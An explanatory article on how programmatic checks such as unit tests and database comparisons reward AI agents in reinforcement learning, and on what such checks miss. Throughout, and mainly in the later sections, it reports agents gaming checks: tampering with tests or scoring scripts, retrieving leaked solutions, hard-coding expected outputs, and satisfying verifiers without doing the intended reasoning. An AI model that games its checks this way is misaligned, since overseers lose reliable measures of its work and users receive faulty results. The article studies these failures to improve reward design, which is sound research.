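# Programmatic success checks in reinforcement learning for AI agents, and what they leave unchecked

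## How programmatic checks turn an agent's work into a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. AI companies now apply it to agents, which are language models that use tools to run commands, edit files, click through applications or call a shop's order system. Many of these agents learn in software environments where a program, called a programmatic check, checks whether the agent did its task. It does this without a human or another model judging the work, usually by running a project's unit tests, comparing a database with the expected one, or querying an application for a record that should be there.

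In a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe reinforcement-learning environments as central to how the leading AI companies train their models. They cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in the following year.

### The training loop

A task consists of more than an instruction. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, a collection of 1,000 desktop tasks across 33 applications, write each task as a triple (x, e, c). Here x is the instruction that the agent receives, e is a procedure that prepares the environment (it creates the files, fills the spreadsheet, sets the browser's bookmarks), and c is a set of success criteria that a program can test. Training on tasks of this kind repeats one cycle:

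1. The training system picks a task and runs e in a fresh copy of the environment, so that every attempt starts from the same state.
2. The agent makes a run, which is one attempt at the task from the initial state to the end. It acts, observes what happened, acts again, and stops when it declares itself finished or reaches a step limit. The record of all this (messages, tool calls, tool outputs, screenshots) is the transcript.
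3. The check executes against whatever the run left behind.
4. The verdict becomes a number, the reward, most often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
5. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that runs like the high-scoring ones become more probable, and the cycle starts again with the adjusted model.

A reward of this sort is an outcome reward, which the system computes once from the result of the run, without scoring individual steps. Training with such rewards is usually called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, traces the name to the training recipe for the model Tülu 3 and credits another model, DeepSeek-R1, with popularizing the approach.

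Several of the checks below come from benchmarks designed mainly to measure agents, but a training algorithm can use the same pass-or-fail results as a reward.

### Unit tests on a code repository

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. Open-source projects accumulate thousands of these tests, along with a public record of bugs and repairs. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a user reports a problem in an "issue", a developer proposes a change in a "pull request", and the maintainers merge the change if they accept it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this record into tasks in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.

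Each of these pull requests contains both a repair and the tests that the developer wrote for it. Jimenez and colleagues put changes to files with a word like "test" in their path into a test patch, and all other changes into the reference solution, or "gold patch". The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the pull request, but neither patch.

For each candidate, the builders then install the old code, apply the test patch, and run the tests before and after applying the gold patch. They log both sets of results and keep the candidate only if at least one test changes from fail to pass.

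Both halves of that condition are necessary. Tests that already passed with the bug in place could not distinguish a repaired repository from an untouched one, so an agent that did nothing would collect the reward. If the tests still failed after the gold patch, the maintainers' own accepted solution would score zero, and presumably so would every good solution an agent might find. That failure could come from a broken installation or from the tests themselves.

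A test can also crash on the old code just because it calls a function that the developer's fix introduced. It will then crash on an agent's correct solution too if the agent gave the function a different name. Jimenez and colleagues therefore drop tasks whose log from the old code contains errors of this type. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a pipeline that builds such tasks automatically in four programming languages, calls the pattern "error2pass" and also concludes that including these tasks makes models look less capable than they are.

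Of the original 90,000 pull requests, 2,294 became tasks. Each task has two lists of tests. FAIL_TO_PASS contains tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it, about nine per task on average. PASS_TO_PASS contains tests that already passed and must still pass, which check that the patch hasn't broken existing behaviour. The median task has 51 of these. The harness applies the agent's patch and runs both lists, and the agent succeeds only if every test passes.

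The same construction is now used directly in training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, describes a pipeline that turns each pull request into a fix patch, a test patch and a script that must fail on the buggy repository and pass on the repaired one. The script's pass or fail result is the reward. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists later benchmarks that extend the idea to other programming languages, issues with images and longer tasks.

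The before-and-after trial shows only that the tests can tell one broken version of the code from one repaired version. An agent will submit a third version, and the trial doesn't guarantee that the tests will classify it correctly. The Qwen Team acknowledges that this validation ensures the tests run and make basic distinctions, but leaves open whether they match the instruction.

### Comparing the final state with a reference

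Much of the work that companies want from agents produces no code to test. When a customer-service agent changes a booking or issues a refund, the result is a changed row in a database. The check can then be a final-state predicate, a program that tests whether stated conditions hold in the environment when the run ends.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an early and much-used example, with 115 tasks in a simulated shop and 50 at a simulated airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to it, reads a policy document and calls tools that read or write the database. Each task includes reference actions, which are the database writes a correct agent would make. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, describes the check as a test oracle (a term from software testing) that compares the final database with the state the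 reference actions would have produced, and checks for required strings in what the agent said to the customer. The reward is the product of the two results, so it is zero if either result is zero.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The reference contains a single write action, returning the bottle with the refund to a particular credit card, and two strings, "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look things up in any order and phrase its replies as it likes. It passes if the return is the only change to the database and both numbers appear in its messages.

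An equality test of this kind needs a task with exactly one correct outcome. To create such tasks, Yao and colleagues rewrote customer instructions until they could find no ambiguity, ran each shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved. They write that a reward of 1 might be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent could issue the return without first asking the customer to confirm. The shop's policy forbids this, but the final database is the same either way.

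### Checkers that query an application

Often nobody can write down the whole correct end state of a phone or desktop computer, because too much of it changes for reasons unrelated to whether the agent succeeded. Task checkers therefore usually look up a few specific facts.

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) provides such checkers for 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. Each task has its own code for preparing the phone, checking success and cleaning up afterwards, and the system sets the clock to the same date and time in October 2023 before every run. For "send a text message to this number with this text", the check is a function called message_exists, which takes the number, the text and the phone's message database. Some tasks average two conditions, so "turn on WiFi and open this app" gives half a point for each part. The system fills in names, numbers and texts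 at random and passes the same values to the checker, so one template can produce a practically unlimited number of tasks.

*WebArena* (2023), a set of simulated websites, checks results with a database query, a call to the site's own programming interface or a script that reads an element of a page. To check whether the agent posted in the "nyc" forum, the program finds the address of the latest post, confirms that it belongs to that forum and looks for the requested content on the page. OpenComputer's checkers read settings from application databases, inspect browsers through their debugging interfaces and parse saved documents. For programs where the result must be saved, the harness tries a final save before it checks.

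OpenComputer applies an average of about seven checks per task and sets the reward to the fraction that pass. Scores would be considerably lower with all-or-nothing credit. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 earned an average reward of 88.4% on these tasks but completed only 68.3% of them. An agent trained on fractional rewards is therefore rewarded for a good deal of work that a user would call unfinished.

Except for τ-bench's search for strings in the agent's replies, these checks all examine the environment's state, because the transcript can differ from what the run did to the environment. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends by telling the user that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

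### What must become true and what must stay the same

Any task's specification has two parts, though people seldom state both. The postcondition is what must be true after the task, for example that the message is in the database or that the bug no longer occurs. The frame condition is what must stay unchanged, such as other messages, other functions, or the customer's other orders.

The second term comes from the "frame problem" in early artificial intelligence. Researchers who described actions in logic found that they had to state what each action left unchanged as well as its effects. To prove that someone could look up a number in the telephone book and then make a call, they had to add a premise that the person still owned a telephone after looking up the number. With n actions and m facts about the world, a full description might need n × m such statements. In *On the frame problem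 in procedure specifications*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) applied the problem to software engineering, where a contract for a procedure typically specifies the desired effects but not what must stay unchanged.

The checks above differ more in their frame conditions than in their postconditions. τ-bench compares the entire database, so any stray write causes a failure. This equality test imposes a strong frame condition, but only on the database. SWE-bench has a partial frame condition in its PASS_TO_PASS list. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a study of a human-screened subset of 500 tasks, points out that the tests come only from the files that the test patch touched, so a patch can break a distant part of the project and still pass. A condition of the form message_exists has no frame condition by itself. It is true if the right message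 exists, even if the agent also texted nine other people. Some environments write frame conditions explicitly. AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, tests for unintended changes as well as for completion, according to a comparison of benchmarks in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

### From the verdict to the update

How an unchecked side effect influences training depends on the arithmetic that turns rewards into updates. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model attempts the same task several times (64 times per question in the original experiments, which scored answers with a learned reward model). Each attempt then gets an "advantage", a measure of how much better it did than its siblings:

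A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of run i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. With an outcome reward, every token (word fragment) the model produced in the run receives the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The method clips the change in probability so that one update cannot move the model too far, and a separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

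Take eight runs at one task, of which three pass. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each pass gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each failure gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. (These figures divide by eight inside the standard deviation. Dividing by seven, the other common convention, gives +1.21 and −0.72; *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.)

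Suppose one of the three passing runs also deleted a folder unrelated to the task, and the check has no condition about that folder. The run still gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.29, the same as the two clean passes. Because the advantage applies to every token of the run, training makes the command that deleted the folder more probable, along with the commands that solved the task.

If the check had included the missing frame condition, only the two clean runs would have passed. Each would have received +1.73, and the destructive run would have received −0.58. Because that one line was omitted, training makes the destructive run's behavior more likely instead of less likely.

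The size of the push also depends on how many siblings passed:

| Passing runs out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If only one run in a group of eight passes a hard task, that run receives a very large positive advantage, regardless of what else it did. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so the group provides no training signal.

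Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division gives extra weight to questions on which the runs nearly all agree. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes it, but then learns less from the rare success on a hard question. Neither method separates a pass that did unchecked damage from any other pass. Without the division, each pass gets +0.625, including the destructive one, because any formula that takes only the verdicts as input treats equal verdicts equally.

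### Errors of the check, and exploits by the agent

A check can pass a run that didn't produce the wanted result, which is a false positive, or fail a run that did, which is a false negative.

False negatives tend to come from checks that require one particular route or detail. *MAPLE* (2026), which tested a phone agent on AndroidWorld, reports that rigid conditions sometimes failed the agent when it had reached the goal by a valid alternative workflow. Brand and Denain found a task in SWE-bench Verified where the issue mentions only negative hours but the tests also cover negative minutes, so a patch that did exactly what the issue requested would fail. They estimate that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed in some way.

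A check is software, so bugs in it can cause false positives. For example, τ-bench's reward function resets the database to compute the reference state and never restores it. Public reports to the benchmark's developers had already described this side effect, and Chen measured how it can affect scores. The benchmark's own runner is unaffected because the function captures the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's separate harness scored each run again after the session, when the database held the reference solution. It recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 runs. Replaying the agents' actual tool calls on a clean database gave 2,883 passes.

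Gupta and Joshi give a simple model of how such errors affect training. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that a wrong result passes and ρ⁻ the probability that a right one fails. Wrong results then earn an average reward of ρ⁺ and right ones 1 − ρ⁻, so the algorithm learns from a gap of J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. If ρ⁺ is 10% and ρ⁻ is 20%, J is 0.7, and the agent still improves, but more slowly. When J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong results, and when J is negative, it favors wrong ones.

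The model assumes that the check errs at random among wrong results and among right ones. A missing condition breaks that assumption. If the check doesn't test for deleted folders, a run that deletes one and otherwise succeeds will pass every time, and an agent can learn to produce such a consistent error. Both error rates also depend on what the designer counts as right. Passing the τ-bench agent that issues a refund without confirmation is correct if the aim is a refund, but a false positive if the aim is a refund under the shop's rules.

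*The Verification Horizon* distinguishes two kinds of false positive. Some arise passively because the tests omit a condition, so a run that happens to violate it still passes. In reward hacking, the agent obtains the reward by actively exploiting a gap between the check and the intended task, for example by finding the original fix online, altering the tests or tampering with the scoring script. Omissions are present in the check before any agent runs, and hacking usually relies on an omission or a leak.

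The Qwen Team looked for such behaviour in the training runs of its model Qwen-Turbo, which passed about 60% of the time overall. In 4.3% of runs, the agent retrieved material containing the solution, and those runs passed 72% of the time. In 3.7%, it tampered with the tests, and those runs passed only 47% of the time. These figures are correlations, and agents may well tamper when they are already failing. Still, the figures suggest that in this environment retrieving the solution helped agents pass, while tampering mostly did not.

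Under GRPO, the two kinds of false positive affect training differently. A successful hack causes the run to pass, so training favours it over honest attempts that fail. Omitting a quality that the check doesn't measure, such as care, doesn't in itself help a run pass. If careless runs pass exactly as often as careful ones, both get the same advantage on average, and training favours neither. But if carelessness makes a pass even slightly more likely, for instance by saving steps under a step limit, training will favour it even though no agent has exploited the check.

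## The case for rewards based on execution and environment state

Defenders of programmatic checks argue that a fixed program, even if it is incomplete, is safer to train against than a reward model, which is the older way of rewarding language models. A reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much people would like a new answer.

### Replacing the reward model

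Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, kept the training objective of the older method and took out the reward model. In its place they put a verification function v(x, y), which gives an answer y to a prompt x a reward of 10 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then maximizes the average of

v(x, y) − β · KL

where KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and β sets the price of moving. This was the original form of "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

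None of the tasks involved an agent. Half of the roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems, for which a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the correct answer. The other half were instructions with a constraint that a program could test. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the method raised the score on grade-school mathematics from 84.3 to 87.6. The average across all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and the safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

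Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward. The verifiable reward alone worked better on the mathematics problems, and the combination gave noisier results elsewhere. But when they trained with the verifiable reward and lowered β, which let the model drift further, the model's average score across benchmarks usually dropped.

Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the idea on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, whose reward came entirely from rules. It was rewarded for a correct final answer or code that passed its test cases, and for using the right format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen models exploit them in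 large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

They still needed reward models, because no rule can decide whether a reply is helpful. When they trained with a helpfulness model, its reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-competition site, fell. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps. This is one project's observation, not a controlled comparison of the two kinds of reward, but it shows the failure that defenders of programmatic checks worry about most.

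### Persuasive text does not change a test result

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) put the argument most bluntly in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*: "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker."

Model judges are much easier to trick. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. Some judges also approved responses that contained only a standard opening phrase. When researchers trained a model against one of these judges, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

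Srivastava and Aggarwal explain why training finds such weaknesses. A learned verifier's score can be split into two parts:

score = true correctness + δ

δ is the verifier's error on that output. Training pushes the sum upward regardless of which part is rising. If outputs with a large δ are easier to reach than correct ones, the model moves toward the outputs with a large δ. Srivastava and Aggarwal conclude that a sufficiently capable model will eventually break any fixed learned verifier.

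The same equation applies to a test suite, though. Tests try a finite number of inputs, while the program has to work on all of them, so δ is 1 for any wrong program that happens to pass. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that if the tests aren't exhaustive, the model will exploit what the tests miss, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs, even though they describe verifiable rewards in the same section as eliminating the risk of reward hacking. Proof checkers have a similar limit. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

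An agent cannot raise its reward from a test run by sounding confident, flattering the reader or announcing that the bug is fixed. It can still get an undeserved reward by submitting faulty code that passes or by interfering with the test, so the claim of immunity is too strong as written.

### Cheap to run, and repeatable with some effort

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. That makes about 5.3 million graded answers, far more than people could mark. A reward model could score that many too, but Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that one trained in advance loses accuracy as the model it grades changes, which doesn't happen with an answer key.

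Checks for agents take longer, since the program may have to build a whole software project and run its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation took so long. It reports only a modest gain in that area, from 42.0% for the earlier DeepSeek-V3 to 49.2% for R1 on SWE-bench Verified.

Running code does not guarantee the same verdict every time, because tests can depend on timing or on the state of the machine. To screen for this in *CodeMidas*, a collection of 5,545 programming tasks for reinforcement learning, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran every check in six fresh containers (isolated copies of the software environment). Each check had to fail in both runs on the unfinished code and pass in all four runs on the reference solution.

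### Errors that engineers can reproduce and fix

Gupta and Joshi summarize an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers in formats it was supposed to handle. Another defect made a checker accept answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. An engineer can trace errors like these to particular lines of code, change those lines, and rerun the checker on the same answers to confirm the repair.

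When a model judge accepts a colon as a correct answer, its developers have no line of code to fix. They can retrain it to reject colons, but they can't tell from its parameters which symbol it will wrongly accept next. Gupta and Joshi report that larger judges are not reliably safer against such tricks.

Finding a checker's defects still takes judgement, and Ye and colleagues delegated some of it to models. A coding agent attempted each task four times. A second agent compared its solutions with the task statement and the test verdicts, looking for false positives and false negatives. Ye and colleagues discarded the tasks with defective checks. The reviewing agent could also be fooled, but it worked before training began and never supplied the reward, so the model in training had no opportunity to learn what would fool it.

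Cleaning the tasks seems to have been worth the effort. On all three test sets that Ye and colleagues used for this comparison, an agent trained on a random 3,000 of the cleaned tasks did better than one trained on about 8,000 tasks built without cleaning and filtering.

### Consequences and appearances

The most ambitious argument comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which distinguishes "human prejudgement" from "grounded rewards". A cooking expert who rates an agent's cake recipe by reading it is prejudging. If someone bakes the cake and reports whether it tasted good, the reward is grounded, even though it comes from a person, because it measures a consequence of the agent's action.

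Prejudgement, they argue, limits an agent's performance. If a rater marks down a strategy because it looks strange, the agent can't learn it, even if it is better than any the rater knows. Their main example of exceeding this limit is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs, many written by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

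By this argument, an agent's reward should depend on a check of the database, not on the agent's account of what it changed. The reward should also depend on the outcome regardless of the method, so a repair that no maintainer would have thought of earns full reward if the tests pass.

Silver and Sutton's argument only partly supports the usual test suite. Running the code produces real consequences, but a developer decided beforehand which of them to measure, and that decision is also a prejudgement. Silver and Sutton contrast open-ended real problems with simulations that have a single, precisely defined reward. For general-purpose agents, they suggest a neural network, more flexible than a fixed program, that selects and combines signals from the environment according to the user's goal and is continually adjusted by the user's feedback. This would let people correct a misaligned reward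 step by step, they write, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". But the reward would again depend on a learned component, with the weaknesses that DeepSeek was trying to avoid.

### What training on tests has achieved

Naman Jain and collaborators built R2E-Gym, a set of programming environments, from the commit histories of software projects. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) reports an early result for coding agents, in which a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The model learned by imitating runs that a stronger model, Claude 3.5, had made in those environments, not by reinforcement learning.

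DeepSWE, released in July 2025, was trained without a teacher's example runs to imitate. Its developers started from the open model Qwen3-32B and trained it on 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks, using only an outcome reward from the test suite. The agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt, averaged over sixteen runs. Jain also reports 59%, a record for open models at the time, but that figure comes from making sixteen attempts at each task and picking one. A model that graded attempts without running any code helped choose among them, so only the 42.2% reflects what the agent could do after training on tests alone.

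In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, for at least 25% of the R2E-Gym tasks it tried, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong. A reward based on tests with many such gaps can evidently still teach an agent to repair software, at least as judged by another benchmark's tests, even though these gaps are not random errors, which mostly just slow learning.

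CodeMidas brings the record up to September 2026. Ye and colleagues had agents remove a working feature from an open-source project, describe its behaviour, and write tests based on what the original code did. The model in training has to rebuild the feature without seeing the tests, which enter its environment only for grading. The tasks come from 3,185 projects in 23 programming languages, and the reward is again pass or fail, with no reward model. Ye and colleagues trained the Xiaomi model MiMo-V2.5 on them with GRPO, and its scores rose on all five outside benchmarks they tried. Three of the results were:

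| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (a 2026 benchmark, unrelated to the 2025 agent) | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| ProgramBench (share of tasks passing at least 95% of their tests) | 4.5% | 21.5% |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 63.7% | 72.2% |

These gains carried over to kinds of work not in the training tasks, such as building whole programs. The trained agent also explored codebases more and checked its own work in more varied ways, though it wasn't directly rewarded for either. But programmatic checks also score these benchmarks, so the results are good evidence that training on tests produces agents that pass other tests. They don't show whether the code improved in ways that no test covers.

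The leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 1, 2026, leaving little room for improvement, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on code quality. This score can't be credited to test-based rewards alone, since developers combine many training methods. Some of it may also come from memorization. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because it was "increasingly contaminated", meaning that material from its tasks had entered training data. A score of 97% leaves 15 failures among 500 tasks, but Brand and Denain's estimate implies that 25 to 50 tasks are flawed. Not every flaw stops a good patch from passing, but a system that passes this many flawed tasks may have seen some of the answers.

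### When a check measures the wrong property

One objection is that a program can measure the wrong thing with perfect accuracy. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies models that satisfy a verifier without doing the reasoning the task was meant to require. In a simple example from inductive logic, the model sees labelled examples and must find a general rule that explains them, but the checker tests only whether the labels come out right. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with verifiable rewards on such a benchmark listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, even though the checker had no bug and nobody tampered with it. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

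Defenders can answer that this gap is at least known and does not change. Anyone can read the checker, see that it never tests for a general rule, and add a test on new examples, where a list of old labels won't help. With a learned judge, nobody can say in advance where the gaps are, and retraining may move them.

This is a good reply for gaps that somebody has found, but the repair can go wrong. In the study of attacks on coding environments, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to close the gaps rejected the correct reference patch, so false negatives replaced false positives. The repair also has to come before the agent finds the gap during training, because an agent can learn to exploit a consistent error.

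Ye and colleagues try to find leaked solutions before the agent being trained does. They have another agent search each environment, and they reject any task where it finds one. A reviewing agent then compares solutions with the written task statement. This can catch a test that doesn't enforce the statement. But if the statement omits a requirement, such as resistance to attack, a solution that ignores that requirement will pass both the review and the tests.

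## The case that written checks leave out much of what people want

Critics of programmatic checks argue that omitted requirements are normal and that training can make the omissions costly. Their argument has three steps:

1. People care about many attributes of a result. Someone who asks for a bug fix also wants code that is secure, readable and reasonably fast, and wants the rest of the program to keep working.
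2. A check names only a few of these attributes, usually the behaviour that somebody thought to test.
3. Training raises the reward, so it is at best indifferent to whatever the check omits. At worst it trades the omitted attributes away for more reward.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third covers two very different outcomes, depending on whether providing the omitted attributes takes resources the agent could otherwise use to pass the check.

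### When pursuing part of a goal makes things worse

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which the worse outcome is certain. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute a person values, and the person's utility U rises with every attribute. A robot, which stands for any AI agent, receives a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L) and rises with each of those. U, the proxy and the constraint below are all continuous functions.

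A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C rises with every attribute, so improving one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, b_i. The robot moves from state to state until the proxy is as high as these limits allow.

Their first theorem is that if the state settles at a final point, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not yet have settled.

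This need not be a disaster, since the floor might be acceptable. The second theorem shows that it will be one if, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Optimizing any incomplete proxy will then eventually push the person's utility to any given level or below, however low, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Loosely, the condition requires that changing the world too far in any direction be either impossible or undesirable. The condition is also necessary. Where it fails, a robot can push some incomplete proxy to its maximum while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

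Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, if each further unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources, and if the extra utility per unit of resources falls toward zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows.

Suppose f measures the code's behaviour that the tests cover, and q measures a quality that no test covers, such as readability. The true value of the code is ln f + ln q, so each extra unit of either adds less value than the one before. Both draw on the same limited effort, so f + q cannot exceed 10. The reward depends only on f.

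| State | f | q | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with six units of effort unused | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| All spare effort goes into f | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| One unit moves from q to f | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Nearly everything moves to f | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Best possible division | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |

The reward rises with each move down the first four rows. True value doubles while the agent uses spare effort, then falls as soon as the agent begins to take effort from q. Once f passes about 9.58, the code is worth less than it was at the start. (With ln f and ln q as the two attributes, the example meets the conditions of the second theorem.)

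The outcome also depends on how low q can go. If something outside the reward kept q from dropping below 1, the agent would stop at (9, 1), with a value of 2.20, and the owner would still have gained from the training. With a floor of 0.001, the final value is about −4.6, and an even lower floor would reduce it further.

The fall also requires f and q to compete for resources. If q uses nothing that f needs, the agent can raise f to 9.9 while q stays at 2, for a value of 2.99, even though the reward still doesn't depend on q.

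Some untested qualities probably don't compete with passing the check. A sensible variable name, for example, takes about as many tokens as a bad one. Other qualities may even help the agent pass, as when clear code makes it easier for the agent to find its mistakes. Work is more likely to compete with passing if it takes many steps and doesn't affect the result of the check, such as writing documentation or trying unusual inputs, especially if the agent has a step limit.

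A pass-or-fail check can also remove the pressure to trade q for f. The theorem assumes that the proxy keeps rising with f, but a test suite gives no further reward once every test passes. If f = 8 is enough to pass, the state (8, 2) already earns full reward, and the agent gains nothing by moving to (9.9, 0.1). On a harder task that the agent passes only some of the time, it may still improve its chances by moving effort from q to f.

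The size of the risk the theorem describes therefore depends on the task. The meta-review (2020) from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, expressed a similar doubt about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be prevented if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant and the proxy values the remaining attributes as the person does. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. In specification terms, holding the omitted attributes constant is a frame condition that covers everything the postcondition leaves out. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to impose, because there are many attributes to protect and nobody knows all of them.

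### Whether an incomplete reward can be safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a weaker question that needs no shared budget: could raising the proxy ever lower the true reward? They compare policies, which are rules (possibly random ones) for choosing actions. Let J₁ be the average true reward that a policy earns and J₂ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

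J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can make the true result worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable. The robot may skip the kitchen, but a plan that scores higher is never worse for the owner than one that scores lower. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. Roughly, leaving things out is safe as long as their combined value is no more than that of the least valuable thing the reward includes.

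For a pass-or-fail check, the test is even simpler, at least for agents whose results never vary. The check and what people want form a hackable pair if some run that passes is worse than some run that fails. For example, a patch that fixes a bug in the date display but also lets strangers log in as administrators could pass, though most owners would prefer a failed run that only left the bug unfixed.

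Language models choose their words partly at random, which makes safety much harder to achieve. Suppose a check gives a reward of 1 for any pass and 0 for a failure, while the true value is 3 for a careful pass, 1 for a careless pass and 0 for a failure. Every pass is better than a failure, but the check can still rank a worse agent higher. An agent that always passes carelessly averages a reward of 1 and a true value of 1. An agent that passes carefully half the time and fails otherwise averages a reward of 0.5 but a true value of 1.5. Even an agent that passes carefully 99% of the time and fails otherwise scores below the one that always passes carelessly.

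Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a set of policies leaves room to shift all the action probabilities slightly, two rewards are unhackable on that set only if they rank every policy in it identically or one of them is constant. This holds even when the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. Their proof that there is always a reward that differs meaningfully from the true one and is still safe to optimize covers only restricted sets, such as a finite list of policies.

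The result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often training will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". One reason is that the definition also counts very good behaviour that earns little proxy reward, which training would be unlikely to find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticizes the definition as "clearly too restrictive" and proposes another, based on proxies that correlate with the true reward. Nobody can certify an incomplete programmatic check as safe just by reading it, because its safety also depends on which policies training is likely to produce.

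### Why authors leave conditions out

People who write checks can't just list the missing conditions, partly because there are too many of them, a difficulty known as the frame problem. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) gives an example from a simulated payment app. The task calls for three payment requests, but a run that sends one of them twice still passes because no test counts the requests.

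Even when an author thinks of a condition to test, they still need a way to decide whether the resulting behaviour is correct. Software engineers call this a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of decades of work, found that research had made great progress on generating test inputs automatically, but that this progress didn't provide the expected results to compare with.

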